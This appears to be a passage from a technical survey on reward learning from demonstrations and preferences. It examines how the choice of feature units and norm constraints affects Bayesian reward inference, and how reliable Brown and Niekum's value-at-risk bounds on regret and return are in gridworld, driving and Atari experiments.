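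The MAP reward scored higher in Beam Rider and Breakout, but by less than the variation between plays. The mean reward was clearly better in Seaquest and in Enduro, where it scored 488 to the MAP reward's 135. Both rewards led to policies that beat the best demonstration in every game, although the MAP policy only narrowly beat it in Seaquest.

These results are weak evidence that averaging is the safer choice. The mean was never clearly worse and in one case was far better, but the standard errors cover only variation between plays of a trained policy. They leave out variation between training runs, which can be large in reinforcement learning, so a second run on the same Enduro reward might have scored quite differently.

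The game results also don't test the expected-return property, which is a mathematical fact about the posterior. The property is that the mean policy has the best average return over many possible true rewards, but each game has only one true reward. The mean policy could therefore lose in a particular game without contradicting the property, and it could win because the training algorithm works better with a smoother reward.

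The Enduro result is also hard to attribute to the use of a single estimate. T-REX produces only one reward too, without averaging over a posterior, yet it scored 587 in Enduro and slightly outperformed the mean reward in Seaquest, the two games in which the MAP reward fell furthest behind. The problem may be that particular MAP vector, which had to fit the comparisons with 64 fixed features and a length of one, whereas T-REX could adjust its whole network. If the posterior had been narrow, the mean and MAP directions would have nearly coincided, so the length of the posterior mean in each game would help to show whether a wide posterior was responsible.

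## How the constraint depends on the scaling of features

The length of a weight vector depends on the units of the features. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* puts the weights on the L2 sphere, and its example features for a car journey include duration in seconds, cost in dollars and peak acceleration in metres per second squared. Suppose a traveller cares only about time and money, and would pay $30 to save an hour. With time in hours, the unit-length weights on time and money are about (−1.00, −0.03). In minutes they are (−0.45, −0.89), and in seconds (−0.01, −1.00).

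A uniform prior on the circle therefore represents a different belief for each unit of time. If the designer knows only that both weights are negative, the prior median for the value of time is one dollar per unit. That is $1 an hour if the feature is in hours, $60 an hour if in minutes, and $3,600 an hour if in seconds.

### A sphere in one set of units is an ellipsoid in another

Suppose a designer multiplies each feature φᵢ by a positive factor sᵢ. To describe the same reward, each weight has to shrink by the same factor:

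φ′ᵢ = sᵢφᵢ and w′ᵢ = wᵢ/sᵢ, so w′·φ′ = w·φ.

If the new weights have length one, the old weights satisfy

Σ (wᵢ/sᵢ)² = 1.

The allowed weights form an ellipsoid that extends a distance sᵢ from the origin along axis i. Recording a feature in larger numbers therefore allows it a larger weight in the original units.

With two features and a uniform prior on the circle, each feature is equally likely to have the larger weight. If the designer multiplies the second feature by 10, a new weight vector (cos θ, sin θ) corresponds to (cos θ, 10 sin θ) in the original units. The second weight is then the larger unless |tan θ| is below 0.1, so its chance of dominating is

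1 − (2/π) arctan(0.1) ≈ 0.94.

With eight features, multiplying one of them by 10 raises its chance of having the largest weight from one in eight to about 86%.

Rescaling also changes the mean of a fixed set of candidates. In the running example, w1 = (1, 0) and w2 = (0.6, 0.8) are equally likely. After the designer multiplies the second feature by 10, w2 becomes (0.6, 0.08), which has length 0.61. Normalizing to length one then multiplies w2 by 1.65 and leaves w1 unchanged. The table shows the effect on the mean reward and on what the learner infers if the person then prefers A to B.

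| Second feature | Length of w2 in original units | Mean return of A | Mean return of B | Choice | Probability of w1 after one answer for A (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| divided by 10 | 0.12 | 1.66 | 1.23 | A | 0.61 |
| unchanged | 1 | 2.80 | 2.88 | B | 0.75 |
| multiplied by 10 | 1.65 | 3.65 | 4.11 | B | 0.85 |

The last column varies because the units also affect the likelihood. With β fixed, a person with a longer w2 answers more reliably, and their chance of picking A falls from 0.46 in the top row to 0.13 in the bottom row. Multiplying every feature by s has the same effect as multiplying β by s. In this example, the one answer is enough to outweigh the choice of units, since the learner then chooses A in all three rows.

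The angle between w1 and w2 also changes, from 86° in the top row to 53° in the middle row and 8° in the bottom row. *Classification as Direction Recovery* (2022) shows that two weight vectors at an angle θ give a random input opposite signs with probability θ/π if the inputs are equally likely to point in every direction. For rewards, the inputs are the feature differences between the options a person compares. The formula gives rates of opposite signs of 48%, 30% and 4% for the three angles. But the true rate cannot depend on the units, so at most one of these figures is right.

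Cosine similarity also has this problem. In *Do we use the Right Measure?*, Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) give a robot navigation example with path length and jerk (sudden changes in acceleration) as features. Two estimates of the weights both have a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the true weights, but one has a regret of 0.08 and the other 0.52. They also prove that the loss in reward can be arbitrarily large for any cosine similarity below one.

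### Feature matching assumes the right scale

The guarantee for feature matching also depends on the units, because it multiplies a limit on the weights by a distance between feature expectations. If the expert follows B and the learner follows A, the worst-case loss under an L2 bound is 2.42. Multiplying the second feature by 10 raises the loss to 22.0, and dividing that feature by 10 instead lowers the loss to 1.02.

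The scale affects the max-margin step twice. The best weights point along the feature gap in the new units, so each weight is proportional to sᵢ times the original gap. Multiplying these weights by the new features adds a second factor of sᵢ. In the earlier example, where the gap is (−0.5, 1.1), multiplying the second feature by 10 gives a reward with weights proportional to (−0.5, 110) in the original units. The algorithm then trains its next policy almost entirely on the second feature.

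Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, call the known scale of the features a "hidden assumption" of Abbeel and Ng's method. In their counterexample, the learner matches the expert on the second feature but falls short by ε on the first, of which the expert collects none. Suppose the true reward gives equal weight to the two features after multiplying them by λ₁ and λ₂. The learner's return divided by the expert's is then

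1 − (λ₁/λ₂) · ε/μ_E,₂,

where μ_E,₂ is the expert's total for the second feature. With ε = 0.1, μ_E,₂ = 1 and λ₁ = 100λ₂, this ratio is −9. The learner has nearly matched the expert's features and still does terribly.

This is consistent with the theorem of Abbeel and Ng. Their guarantee limits the difference between the two returns, not their ratio, and it assumes a bound on the true weights for the features as the algorithm measures them. If λ₁ is large, the true weights violate that bound. The example shows that the bound is a real assumption about the person and the units together, and that the arbitrary scale of a reward does not justify it.

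Neu and Szepesvári also tested the effect on 10-by-10 grids with five features. They multiplied the feature vector by random invertible matrices, so the true reward was still a weighted sum of the features. The average error of the max-margin policy, measured as the squared difference from the expert's action probabilities, rose from 0.047 to 0.070. The results on the original features varied so much that this increase alone is weak evidence. Two versions of their own gradient method, which share the same objective, give a clearer comparison. The error rose from 0.001 to 0.026 with ordinary gradient steps, which depend on the coordinates of the weights, but did not rise with "natural" gradient steps, which measure distance by how much the policy changes.

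Their second test problem, about sailing, shows how much weights can differ in practice. Five of its six features have weights between −1 and −4, and the sixth has a weight of −100,000. When the vector is scaled to unit length, the first five weights are all at most 0.00004 in size. A uniform prior on the sphere makes such a vector extremely unlikely, but a designer could remove the imbalance by multiplying the sixth feature by 100,000, which would change its weight to −1.

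### Duplicated features, rotations and learned features

A designer can also change the constraint by listing a feature more than once, even if its units stay the same. If m features are identical, only the sum of their weights affects the reward. Under a uniform prior on the L2 sphere, this sum has √m times the standard deviation of a single weight. Listing a feature m times therefore changes the prior over reward directions in the same way as multiplying the feature by √m. Two copies raise the feature's chance of outweighing a feature listed once from 50% to 61%, and a hundred copies raise it to 94%.

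Under an L1 bound, duplicating a feature doesn't change the worst case, because splitting a weight between copies leaves the sum of absolute weights the same. If the second feature in the example appears twice, the largest loss stays at 2.2 under the L1 bound but rises from 2.42 to 3.27 under the L2 bound. But a uniform prior on the L1 sphere still shifts towards the duplicated feature.

Strongly correlated features behave like partial duplicates. For example, a designer might include both peak acceleration and jerk as signs of a collision, and so give collisions more prior weight than intended. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* describes a method meant to remove such redundancy before any weights are fitted. The method uses a graph of which measurements cause which others to choose the lowest-cost set that accounts for all the measurements of interest. This requires the designer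 to know the causal graph.

Rotating the feature axes does not affect an L2 constraint. If M is a rotation matrix, then (Mw)·(Mφ) = w·φ and Mw has the same Euclidean length as w. However, rotation can change the L1 norm. Rotating (1, 0) by 45° gives (0.71, 0.71), whose absolute values sum to 1.41, so normalizing it to unit L1 norm shortens it.

However, treating all directions alike can require many more training examples when only a few features matter. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, studied logistic regression, which has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model. With an L1 limit on the weights, the number of examples needed grows logarithmically with the number of irrelevant features. For any method unaffected by rotating the features, including logistic regression with an L2 limit, it grows at least linearly in the worst case. With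 100 training examples and one relevant feature out of 1,000, the L1 version had a very low error rate, while the L2 version did little better than guessing.

*Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) extends the point to gradient descent without any limit on the weights. If the weights start at zero, rotating the inputs rotates the whole training path, so training spreads its updates over many irrelevant directions. These results only partly apply to unit-norm constraints, because Ng chose the size of the limit using held-out data, whereas a unit norm fixes it in advance.

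Features learned by a neural network have no natural units. Brown and colleagues trained the 64 features of Bayesian REX, φ(s), to predict the player's action, the next state, the time between two frames and the frame itself, as well as the ranking of the demonstrations. Doubling one feature and halving the next layer's weights applied to it would leave all these predictions unchanged. The frame-reconstruction task used a variational autoencoder, which usually includes a term that discourages very large or very small features, so the scale is probably not entirely arbitrary. But nothing ties it to how much a person cares about whatever a feature represents.

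Under an L2 constraint, rotating these 64 features does not affect Bayesian REX, but stretching them can. Because β stays at 1, larger network outputs also make the learner treat the ranking as more reliable. The scale of these outputs appears to vary between games. With unit-length weights, the average predicted reward of a skilled human run was about 0.012 per step in Beam Rider and 0.074 in Enduro, although the two games also differ in other ways.

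### Rare collisions in a driving simulator

Scaling every feature to the range 0 to 1 does not solve the problem, as an experiment by Brown and Niekum shows. In their simulator, a car drives faster than the traffic on a three-lane highway. The reward has six binary features. Five mark whether the car is in one of the three lanes or on the off-road strip on either side, and the sixth marks a collision. The learner saw one demonstration of 100 steps, in which the car changed lanes at random but never hit another car or left the road.

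Brown and Niekum then applied their two upper bounds on regret to three hand-made policies, again with the weights on the L1 sphere. In the table, the worst-case bound is the largest gap on any single feature, and the posterior bound is based on the 0.95 value at risk. The figures are averages over 20 repetitions.

| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound | Posterior bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
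| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case bound ranks the safe policy last. The car is always in some lane but only sometimes in a collision, so lane features can produce larger gaps between a policy's feature totals and the demonstration's. With a discount factor of 0.9, a feature that is active at every step has a discounted total of 10. A policy that never left the right lane would differ by about 6.7 on the right-lane feature from a demonstration that spent a third of its time there. The worst-case reward for the safe policy is therefore probably one that strongly penalizes driving in the right lane, although nothing in the demonstration suggests such a penalty.

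If the collision figures are per 100 steps, which is consistent with the bounds, the discounted collision totals are about 1.4 for the careless policy and 4.3 for the aggressive one. Multiplying the collision feature by 5 would then raise their worst-case bounds to about 7 and 21 and leave the safe policy's bound at 5.51, so the ranking would be correct. But to choose that factor, the designer has to judge in advance how much a collision might matter compared with a step in the wrong lane.

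The posterior bound ranks the policies correctly without this adjustment, even though its uniform prior gives collisions only a sixth of the total absolute weight on average. The demonstration makes up for the low weight because the driver used all the lanes and consistently avoided other cars. This is good evidence that data can correct a poor choice of scale, at least for ranking. The bounds for the safe and careless policies are fairly close, however, and the experiment can't show whether the bounds were accurate because it had no true reward function.

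Ellis and colleagues raise the opposite concern about rare features. They argue that if a weight matters for only a few trajectories, a learner that tries to identify all the weights equally well wastes questions on it. That is reasonable when the goal is to predict most comparisons correctly. But in the driving example the rare feature matters most, because each collision is much worse than a lane change, so how often a feature is active doesn't determine how large its weight should be allowed to be.

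### Bounding, standardizing and whitening

A simple remedy is to keep every feature between 0 and 1, as Abbeel and Ng do. If the designer divides each duration by the longest possible one, it no longer matters whether durations are measured in seconds or hours. However, the scaled feature then depends on that maximum. If the designer allows for a ten-hour journey but most take 20 minutes, the feature will hardly vary in practice. Features with the same range can also have very different totals, as the driving experiment showed.

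Standardizing divides each feature by its standard deviation over a set of reference states, so the prior no longer depends on the features' units. A binary feature that is active in a share p of the states has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 when p is one half and about 0.1 when p is 1%. Standardizing therefore allows the rarer feature about five times as much weight per occurrence. This suits rare, important features such as collisions, but it also magnifies rare features that don't matter.

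Many standardizing routines also subtract each feature's mean, which adds a constant to the reward at every step. Dividing without subtracting is therefore safer if the person compares runs of different lengths.

Standardizing also does nothing about duplicates, and Ng notes that it breaks the invariance to rotation. Whitening deals with both problems by removing the correlations between features too. Let C be the covariance matrix of the features over the reference states. Whitening replaces φ and w by

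φ′ = C^(−1/2) φ and w′ = C^(1/2) w.

Whitened features have variance one and are uncorrelated. They are determined only up to a rotation, so whitening gives a well-defined constraint with the L2 norm but not with L1. After whitening, the angle between two weight vectors is a better guide to how often they disagree. It is still not exact in general, since *Classification as Direction Recovery* points out that its condition for an exact match is stronger than uncorrelated features.

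Whitening makes each new feature a mixture of the old ones, so a designer can no longer easily read the weights or expect most of them to be zero. It also requires enough data to estimate the covariance matrix C, which has 2,080 distinct entries for 64 features. If the reference states hardly vary in some direction, whitening magnifies the noise in that direction. Exact duplicate features make C impossible to invert, so the designer has to drop the redundant direction before whitening.

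Another approach is to base the penalty on the loss on the data instead of directly on the weights. *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (2016) points out that the usual L1 and L2 penalties pull parameters towards a particular point, and so depend on the coordinates. Invertible linear changes of the inputs do not affect the paper's loss-based penalty.

### Fixing the variance of the reward

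A designer can get the effect of whitening without transforming any features, by fixing the variance of the reward instead of the length of the weights. Over the reference states,

Var[R(s)] = Var[w·φ(s)] = wᵀCw.

Requiring this to equal one is the same as requiring the whitened weights C^(1/2)w to have Euclidean length one. To see that it does not depend on the description of the features, replace φ by Mφ for any invertible matrix M. The same reward then has weights M^(−T)w, where M^(−T) is the inverse of the transpose of M, and the covariance matrix becomes MCMᵀ. The variance is

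(M^(−T)w)ᵀ (MCMᵀ) (M^(−T)w) = wᵀCw.

Changing the units of features, rotating them or mixing them does not affect this rule. Adding a constant to the reward also does not change its variance, so the weights (1, 0) and (2, 1) in the earlier two-region example have the same variance, and their regrets agree under this rule. The rationality parameter β also has a clearer meaning, since it now measures reliability per standard deviation of reward.

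The result depends on the reference states. Suppose both features in the running example are binary and occur independently. The table scales w1 and w2 to give a reward variance of one, then averages them with equal probabilities.

| Reference states with feature 1 active | Reference states with feature 2 active | Mean return of A | Mean return of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 5.60 | 5.76 | B |
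| 50% | 1% | 7.19 | 8.06 | B |
| 1% | 50% | 18.29 | 14.70 | A |

Multiplying either feature by 10 would not change this table. But choosing different reference states changes which policy the learner prefers, even though the person and the two policies stay the same.

The states in the demonstrations can be a poor reference for setting a constraint because experts avoid bad states. Brown and Niekum's demonstration contains no collisions, so the collision feature has zero variance and the constraint would put no limit on its weight. The worst-case regret of any policy that collides would then be infinite. *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling* (2021) uses the expert's states for a different purpose, comparing learned rewards in simulation. It shifts the average reward to zero and picks the scale that brings each reward closest to the true one over those states.

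States from a worse driver would avoid this, but they might not correct the ranking. If the careless driver's collision figure is per 100 steps and it spends a third of its time in each lane, standardizing on its states scales up the collision feature by a factor of only about 1.4 relative to a lane feature. The worst-case bound would still rank the careless driver as the safest. It would rank behind the safe driver only if collisions occurred in fewer than about 1.4% of the reference states.

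Language-model researchers face the same choice when they rescale reward-model scores. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) divides every score by the typical standard deviation among responses to the same prompt, measured in advance on 100 prompts. For one reward model, this divisor ranged from 0.0053 to 0.0099 across the settings tested, so even similar reference sets can give scales that differ by almost a factor of two. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines reward variance relative to a particular policy, because the variance measures how well the scores separate the outputs that policy is likely to produce.

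If the reference is the policy being trained, the scale changes as the policy learns. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) examines this for methods that divide rewards by their standard deviation in each batch. These methods usually penalize the model for moving away from its starting point. Dividing the reward by its standard deviation has the same effect as multiplying that penalty by the standard deviation, so the balance between reward and penalty shifts during training. A fixed reference set avoids this, but it may become unrepresentative of what the policy does.

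The statistic used for scaling also matters. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) divided each simulated user's rewards by their mean over a sample of states. In a maze task, this gave badly biased rewards and the method failed. Dividing by the mean is risky because it can be close to zero and because it changes when a constant is added to the reward. Adding a constant doesn't change the standard deviation, which is close to zero only when the reward is almost the same in every reference state.

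*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) gives some reason to think that the exact choice of reference data is not always critical. EPIC, its measure of distance between rewards, removes potential shaping and then cancels the scale by computing a correlation over a chosen distribution of transitions. In the paper's tests, the distance was robust to the choice of distribution. This is encouraging for reference data that cover all the relevant behaviour, but no statistic can set a sensible scale for a feature that never varies in the data.

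## Upper bounds on regret when the absolute weights sum to one

Fixing the scale of each feature does not fix the length of w, and regret has no useful bound unless that length is limited. Suppose a learner knows that a person's weights are (r, 0), pointing along w1, but does not know their length r. The person has just preferred A to B, and choosing B would give a regret of r. The probability of the person's answer, 1/(1 + e⁻ʳ) when β = 1, keeps rising with r, so the answer is never evidence against large values of r. If the prior on r is flat from 0 to a limit L, the 95th percentile of regret is therefore at least 0.95L. This bound depends mostly on the designer's choice of L, and further answers of the same kind would not lower it.

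Brown and Niekum avoid this by requiring the absolute weights to sum to one. Their main method bounds the value at risk (VaR) of regret over the posterior instead of worst-case regret. The α-VaR is the smallest number that regret stays at or below with posterior probability α.

### Sorting the sampled regrets

To bound the regret of a policy π, the method takes four steps.

1. Draw N weight vectors w⁽¹⁾, …, w⁽ᴺ⁾ from the posterior, using the walk on the L1 sphere described earlier.
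2. For each one, find the return V*(w⁽ⁱ⁾) of the best policy under that reward, and compute the regret Zᵢ = V*(w⁽ⁱ⁾) − w⁽ⁱ⁾·μ(π).
3. Sort the regrets in ascending order, so that Y₁ ≤ Y₂ ≤ … ≤ Y_N.
4. Return Y_j, where

j = ⌈Nα + z √(Nα(1 − α)) − 1/2⌉.

Here z is the 1 − δ quantile of the standard normal distribution, and the brackets mean rounding up. For 95% confidence, δ = 0.05 and z = 1.645.

The second step adds little computation, since the sampler has already solved for the best policy under every weight vector. Each regret compares π with the best policy for a sampled reward, not with the states that the demonstrator visited, so the method also works with partial or imperfect demonstrations. It can also cover starting states that have no demonstrations.

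If the samples are independent, each one falls below the true α-VaR with probability α, so the number below it follows a binomial distribution. Y_j is at least as large as the α-VaR whenever at most j − 1 samples fall below it. The index formula uses a normal approximation to the binomial distribution and gives the smallest j for which Y_j is at least the α-VaR with probability 1 − δ.

With the 495 samples that Brown and Niekum keep, the plain estimate of the 0.95-VaR is the 471st smallest regret, and the formula gives the 478th. Brown later replaced the approximation with the exact binomial probability, under which the 478th regret gives only about 94% confidence, so the 479th is needed. For the 0.99-VaR, both calculations give the 494th, the second-largest regret.

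### Confidence and quantile

The method uses two percentages, often both 95%, for different kinds of uncertainty. The quantile α sets how much of the learner's uncertainty about the person's weights the bound should cover. This uncertainty would remain even with unlimited computing power. The confidence 1 − δ accounts for the error in estimating that quantile from a limited number of the sampler's draws.

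More sampling can move the bound closer to the 95% point of the sorted regrets, but not below it. With 4,950 samples instead of 495, the formula gives the 4,728th regret, so the bound moves from the 96.6% point to the 95.5% point. Lowering the quantile itself requires more demonstrations or a better policy.

The formula also assumes independent samples, but neighbouring samples from a random walk tend to be similar. If 495 samples were only as informative as 99 independent ones, 95% confidence would require the 98th regret out of 99. That corresponds to about the 490th of 495, so the published index would be too low.

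### The grid experiment and the cap on regret

Brown and Niekum also ran tests with perfect demonstrations, using 200 random 9-by-9 grids of the same kind as in the noisy-demonstration test, with one of eight binary features active in each cell. A move goes in the intended direction 70% of the time and sideways otherwise, and the discount factor is 0.9. Each demonstration is 100 steps of an optimal policy. The demonstrations start in turn from nine cells spread across the grid, and the true regret is averaged over all nine.

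They removed repeated state-action pairs from the data because they had found the likelihood was sensitive to pairs that occur much more often than others.

The first test evaluated the best policy for the MAP reward. The VaR bounds were highly accurate and much tighter than the worst-case feature-count bound. A second test evaluated the policy found by Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm, so that the bounds could be compared with a published guarantee for that algorithm. The table gives averages over the 200 grids, and the calculation in its last row uses only the norm constraint.

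| Upper bound on regret | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95-VaR | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| 0.99-VaR | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Hoeffding-style bound | 142.6 | 63.8 | 47.5 | 100% |
| Cap implied by the L1 norm | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100% |

(Brown and Niekum's text calls the published figures average bound errors, meaning the bound minus the true regret, while the caption of their table calls them bounds. The Hoeffding figures fall exactly with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so those at least are the bounds themselves.)

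The Hoeffding-style bound is the sample bound of Syed and Schapire given earlier, which rests on Hoeffding's inequality, a limit on how far an average of bounded observations is likely to stray from its expected value. Brown and Niekum solved it for the error ε after m demonstrations:

ε = 3/(1 − γ) · √((2/m) log(2k/δ)),

where k is the number of features.

Even without demonstrations, the L1 constraint gives a tighter bound than the Hoeffding figures of 142.6, 63.8 and 47.5, so those figures add no information. At a discount factor of 0.9, a feature's discounted total lies between 0 and 10, so no feature gap in these grids can exceed 10, and therefore neither can regret under L1 weights.

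For eight features and 95% confidence, the formula itself gives somewhat smaller values, about 102, 46 and 34, but these also exceed the cap. The bound from the formula first drops below 10 at 104 demonstrations. Based on the published figures, it would take 204 demonstrations.

Brown and Niekum describe their bounds as two to three orders of magnitude tighter than the Hoeffding-style bound, which they calculate would need 23,146 demonstrations to match the 0.95-VaR bound with one. The cap is a more informative comparison. The 0.95-VaR bound is about 11 times smaller than the cap after one demonstration and 75 times smaller after nine.

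For most rewards, the largest possible regret is well below the cap. With one active feature per cell, regret is at most ten times the difference between the largest and smallest weights. This difference averages 0.51 for eight weights drawn uniformly from the L1 sphere, so a typical reward allows a regret of at most about 5.

An advantage of the Hoeffding-style bound is that its 95% confidence refers to the random sampling of the demonstrations and holds for every true weight vector in the permitted set, whereas the VaR bound also depends on the prior and on the model of how the person behaves.

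### Why the bounds were accurate

The true weights in the experiment came from the same distribution as the prior, which alone explains much of the 98% accuracy. If w comes from the prior and the data come from the assumed likelihood, the true w is statistically just another draw from the posterior. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) describes this as the basis of a standard check on Bayesian software, in which researchers simulate true values from the prior and see whether the posterior covers them as often as it should. *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) states that any posterior region contains the true value at its nominal rate, averaged over the process that generates the data, so a 95% region contains it 95% of the time.

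We can calculate the VaR bound's expected accuracy if we assume that the true regret and the 495 sampled regrets are independent draws from the same distribution. The true regret is then equally likely to take any of the 496 places in the combined order, so it is at or below the 478th sampled regret with probability 478/496, or 96.4%. For the 0.99-VaR, the probability is 494/496, or 99.6%. The published accuracies of 98% and 100% are close to these values.

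The match should not be exact, because the demonstrator was optimal and the model assumed a softmax choice with c = 100. The two are nearly the same at that setting, since an action that is worse than the best one by only 0.05 is about 148 times less likely to be chosen. Removing repeated pairs also changes the likelihood slightly.

The same reasoning holds without demonstrations, so a bound computed from the prior would also be about 96% accurate, though much looser. The high accuracy is therefore good evidence that the sampler and the index formula work, but not that the learner extracts something useful from demonstrations. The evidence for that is the drop in the bounds from 0.94 to 0.13.

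A bound that is accurate on average over the prior can also fail every time for some people. In the running example, suppose the learner has no data and its prior is uniform on the L1 sphere. A's regret is −w₁ + 2.2w₂ when that is positive and zero otherwise, where w₁ and w₂ are now the weights on the two features. The bound is the 0.95-VaR of this regret, which is 2.03. It is right for 95% of people drawn from the prior, but it is always too low for a person who cares only about the second feature, whose weights are (0, 1) and for whom A's regret is 2.2. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) makes the general point that Bayesian inference is calibrated only on average over the prior and not for any single true value.

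A stricter test would draw the true weights from a different distribution, for instance one representing people who each care about only one or two kinds of terrain. It should also check what happens when the assumed likelihood is wrong, since in the noisy-demonstration test the bounds often fell below the true regret when c was too high.

### Policies with deliberate mistakes

The calibration argument also requires that whoever chose the policy under test knew no more about the true reward than can be inferred from the data. In a further experiment, Brown and Niekum broke this condition by taking the optimal policy for the true reward and replacing its action with a non-optimal one in 0, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 randomly chosen cells out of 81.

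With no mistakes, every bound was necessarily accurate in every grid, because the true regret is zero and no sampled regret is negative. As the number of mistakes grew, accuracy after one demonstration fell for all the VaR bounds except the 0.99-VaR. Accuracy after nine demonstrations also tended to fall, but it stayed above 95% even with mistakes in 64 cells.

The drop probably comes from how they built the policies. Each replaced action is a mistake under the true reward but may be good under some other rewards in the posterior. The true regret is then likely to be among the larger values in the sample, and a quantile is more likely to fall below it. More demonstrations reduce the problem by removing rewards under which the mistakes seem harmless. The nine-demonstration result is therefore the more convincing evidence that the method works for arbitrary policies, though it still uses the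 matching prior.

All the bounds were loose after one demonstration, but the average error of the worst-case feature-count bound was about four times that of the loosest VaR bound.

### Avoiding the red cells

A learner can also use the bound to improve a policy. Brown and Niekum give an example of a grid with white and red cells and a goal in the centre. A single demonstration shows that red is worse than white but not by how much, and the learner must also act from a second starting cell. Under the most likely reward, red is only slightly worse than white, so the policy for that reward crosses red cells.

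Starting from that policy, the learner tries changing the action in each state, makes the one change that lowers the 0.99-VaR of regret the most, and repeats until no single change helps. The resulting policy avoids the red cells. The extra steps add little regret if red is only slightly worse than white, and they prevent a large loss if red is much worse.

This search can stop at a policy that can be improved only by changing its actions in several states at once. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, point out that finding the policy with the best VaR is NP-hard, so no efficient exact method is likely to exist. VaR also doesn't depend on how bad the outcomes beyond the quantile are. If w2 has probability 4% in the running example and w1 has 96%, the 0.95-VaR of A's regret is zero, and it would still be zero if A's regret under w2 were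 a thousand times larger.

They therefore use the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. A linear program can optimize it, which took about two minutes on a laptop for a grid with 3,600 states. Their method can also balance CVaR against average performance.

The chosen policy can depend on whether CVaR is applied to return or to return relative to the demonstrator. In a similar test with red and white cells, the policy with the best CVaR of return took a shortcut through one red cell, because white cells might also carry a penalty. The policy with the best CVaR of return relative to the demonstrator avoided red cells, because the demonstrator had visited only white ones. Brown leaves CVaR of regret against the best policy to future work.

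The bound can also guide which questions to ask. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compute the VaR of regret separately for each starting state and ask the person what to do in the state where it is highest. They stop once the highest value falls below a threshold. In 8-by-8 grids with 48 features, this reduced regret faster than asking about random states or about the states where the best action was most uncertain under the posterior.

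Brown acknowledges that a threshold on raw regret is hard to choose without context. The L1 constraint makes this harder because the absolute weights must sum to one. With one active feature per cell, the average difference between the largest and smallest weights falls from 0.51 with 8 features to 0.16 with 48, so the same threshold is a much weaker requirement with 48 features.

### How the norm can reorder policies

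Changing the norm rescales each sample by its own factor. If w has Euclidean length one, scaling it to the L1 sphere divides every regret under it by ‖w‖₁, which ranges from 1 to √k. This can change both the sorted order of the regrets and the ranking of policies by their bounds.

The regrets of A and B calculated at the start show the effect. If w1 and w2 are the only candidates and each has a probability above 5%, the 0.95-VaR of each policy is the larger of its two regrets.

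| Constraint | 0.95-VaR of A | 0.95-VaR of B | Policy with the lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 sphere | 1.16 | 1 | B |
| L1 sphere | 0.83 | 1 | A |

A designer who chooses the policy with the lower bound would deploy B in one case and A in the other, even though the evidence about the person is the same in both.

The VaR of A falls to zero after enough answers in favour of A. If the candidates start out equally likely and β = 1, three such answers in a row bring the probability of w2 below 5% on the L2 sphere, which is enough. On the L1 sphere this takes four answers, because the shorter w2 also implies less reliable choices.

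For a given set of samples, the L2 bound is between 1 and √k times the L1 bound, where k is the number of features. If two policies' bounds differ by more than a factor of √k, their order is therefore the same under both norms. The driving task has six features, so √k is about 2.45. The bounds of 0.85 for the safe driver and 2.44 for the one who aims at other cars differ by more than this factor. The careless driver's bound of 1.09 is within this factor of both, so its order relative to them is not guaranteed.

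With many features, a reversal also requires unusual samples. For directions drawn uniformly in 64 dimensions, ‖w‖₁ is about 6.4 and typically varies by 3%, so changing the norm divides nearly every regret by about the same number. Reversals are more likely when some plausible rewards depend on a few features and others on many.

Brown and colleagues put the samples in their robust method on the L2 sphere, citing the earlier L1 work as a precedent and reasoning that scaling a reward does not affect its optimal policy. This is true of each reward separately, but a risk measure compares losses across rewards, so the choice of norm can change the result. If the learner in the running example can randomize between A and B, the mixture with the smallest worst-case regret picks A with probability 0.46 on the L2 sphere and 0.55 on the L1 sphere.

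A different convention could reverse a safety decision in the red-cell example. Suppose a shortcut crosses one red cell, a detour crosses five white cells, and the posterior allows red to be from 1 to 99 times as costly as white. If the two costs sum to one, the largest regret is 0.94 for the shortcut and 2 for the detour, so the shortcut looks safer. If the designer instead fixes the cost of a white cell at one, the largest regrets are 94 and 4, so the detour looks safer. The second convention makes sense if the designer knows the cost of a white cell, for example in fuel or time, and is unsure only about red.

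## Lower bounds on return from unit-length weights in Atari games

Computing regret requires finding the best policy for every sampled reward, and finding even one takes hours in an Atari game. Brown and colleagues therefore bound a policy's return instead. Their method, Bayesian REX, gives a number that the return will probably exceed, regardless of the best possible return.

### Computing the bound

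To bound the return of a policy π, the method takes three steps.

1. Run the policy 100 times, add up the 64 learned features over each run, and average the sums. This estimates Φ(π), the policy's expected feature sums. They correspond to μ(π) without discounting.
2. Take the dot product of Φ(π) with every sampled unit-length weight vector, which gives one predicted return per sample.
3. Sort the predicted returns and report the 5th percentile.

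With 9,750 samples, the bound is roughly the 488th lowest return. If the posterior is right, the true return exceeds the bound with 95% probability. Only the first step involves playing the game, so the same 100 runs can be reused for every sampled reward. The bound applies to the average return over runs, so a policy that usually does well but occasionally does terribly can still have a high bound.

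Unlike the regret bound, the bound on return includes no margin for the limited number of samples. By the earlier estimate, a run of the sampler may be equivalent to only about 80 independent draws. The 5th percentile of 80 draws is about the fourth lowest, but 95% confidence in the bound would require using the lowest.

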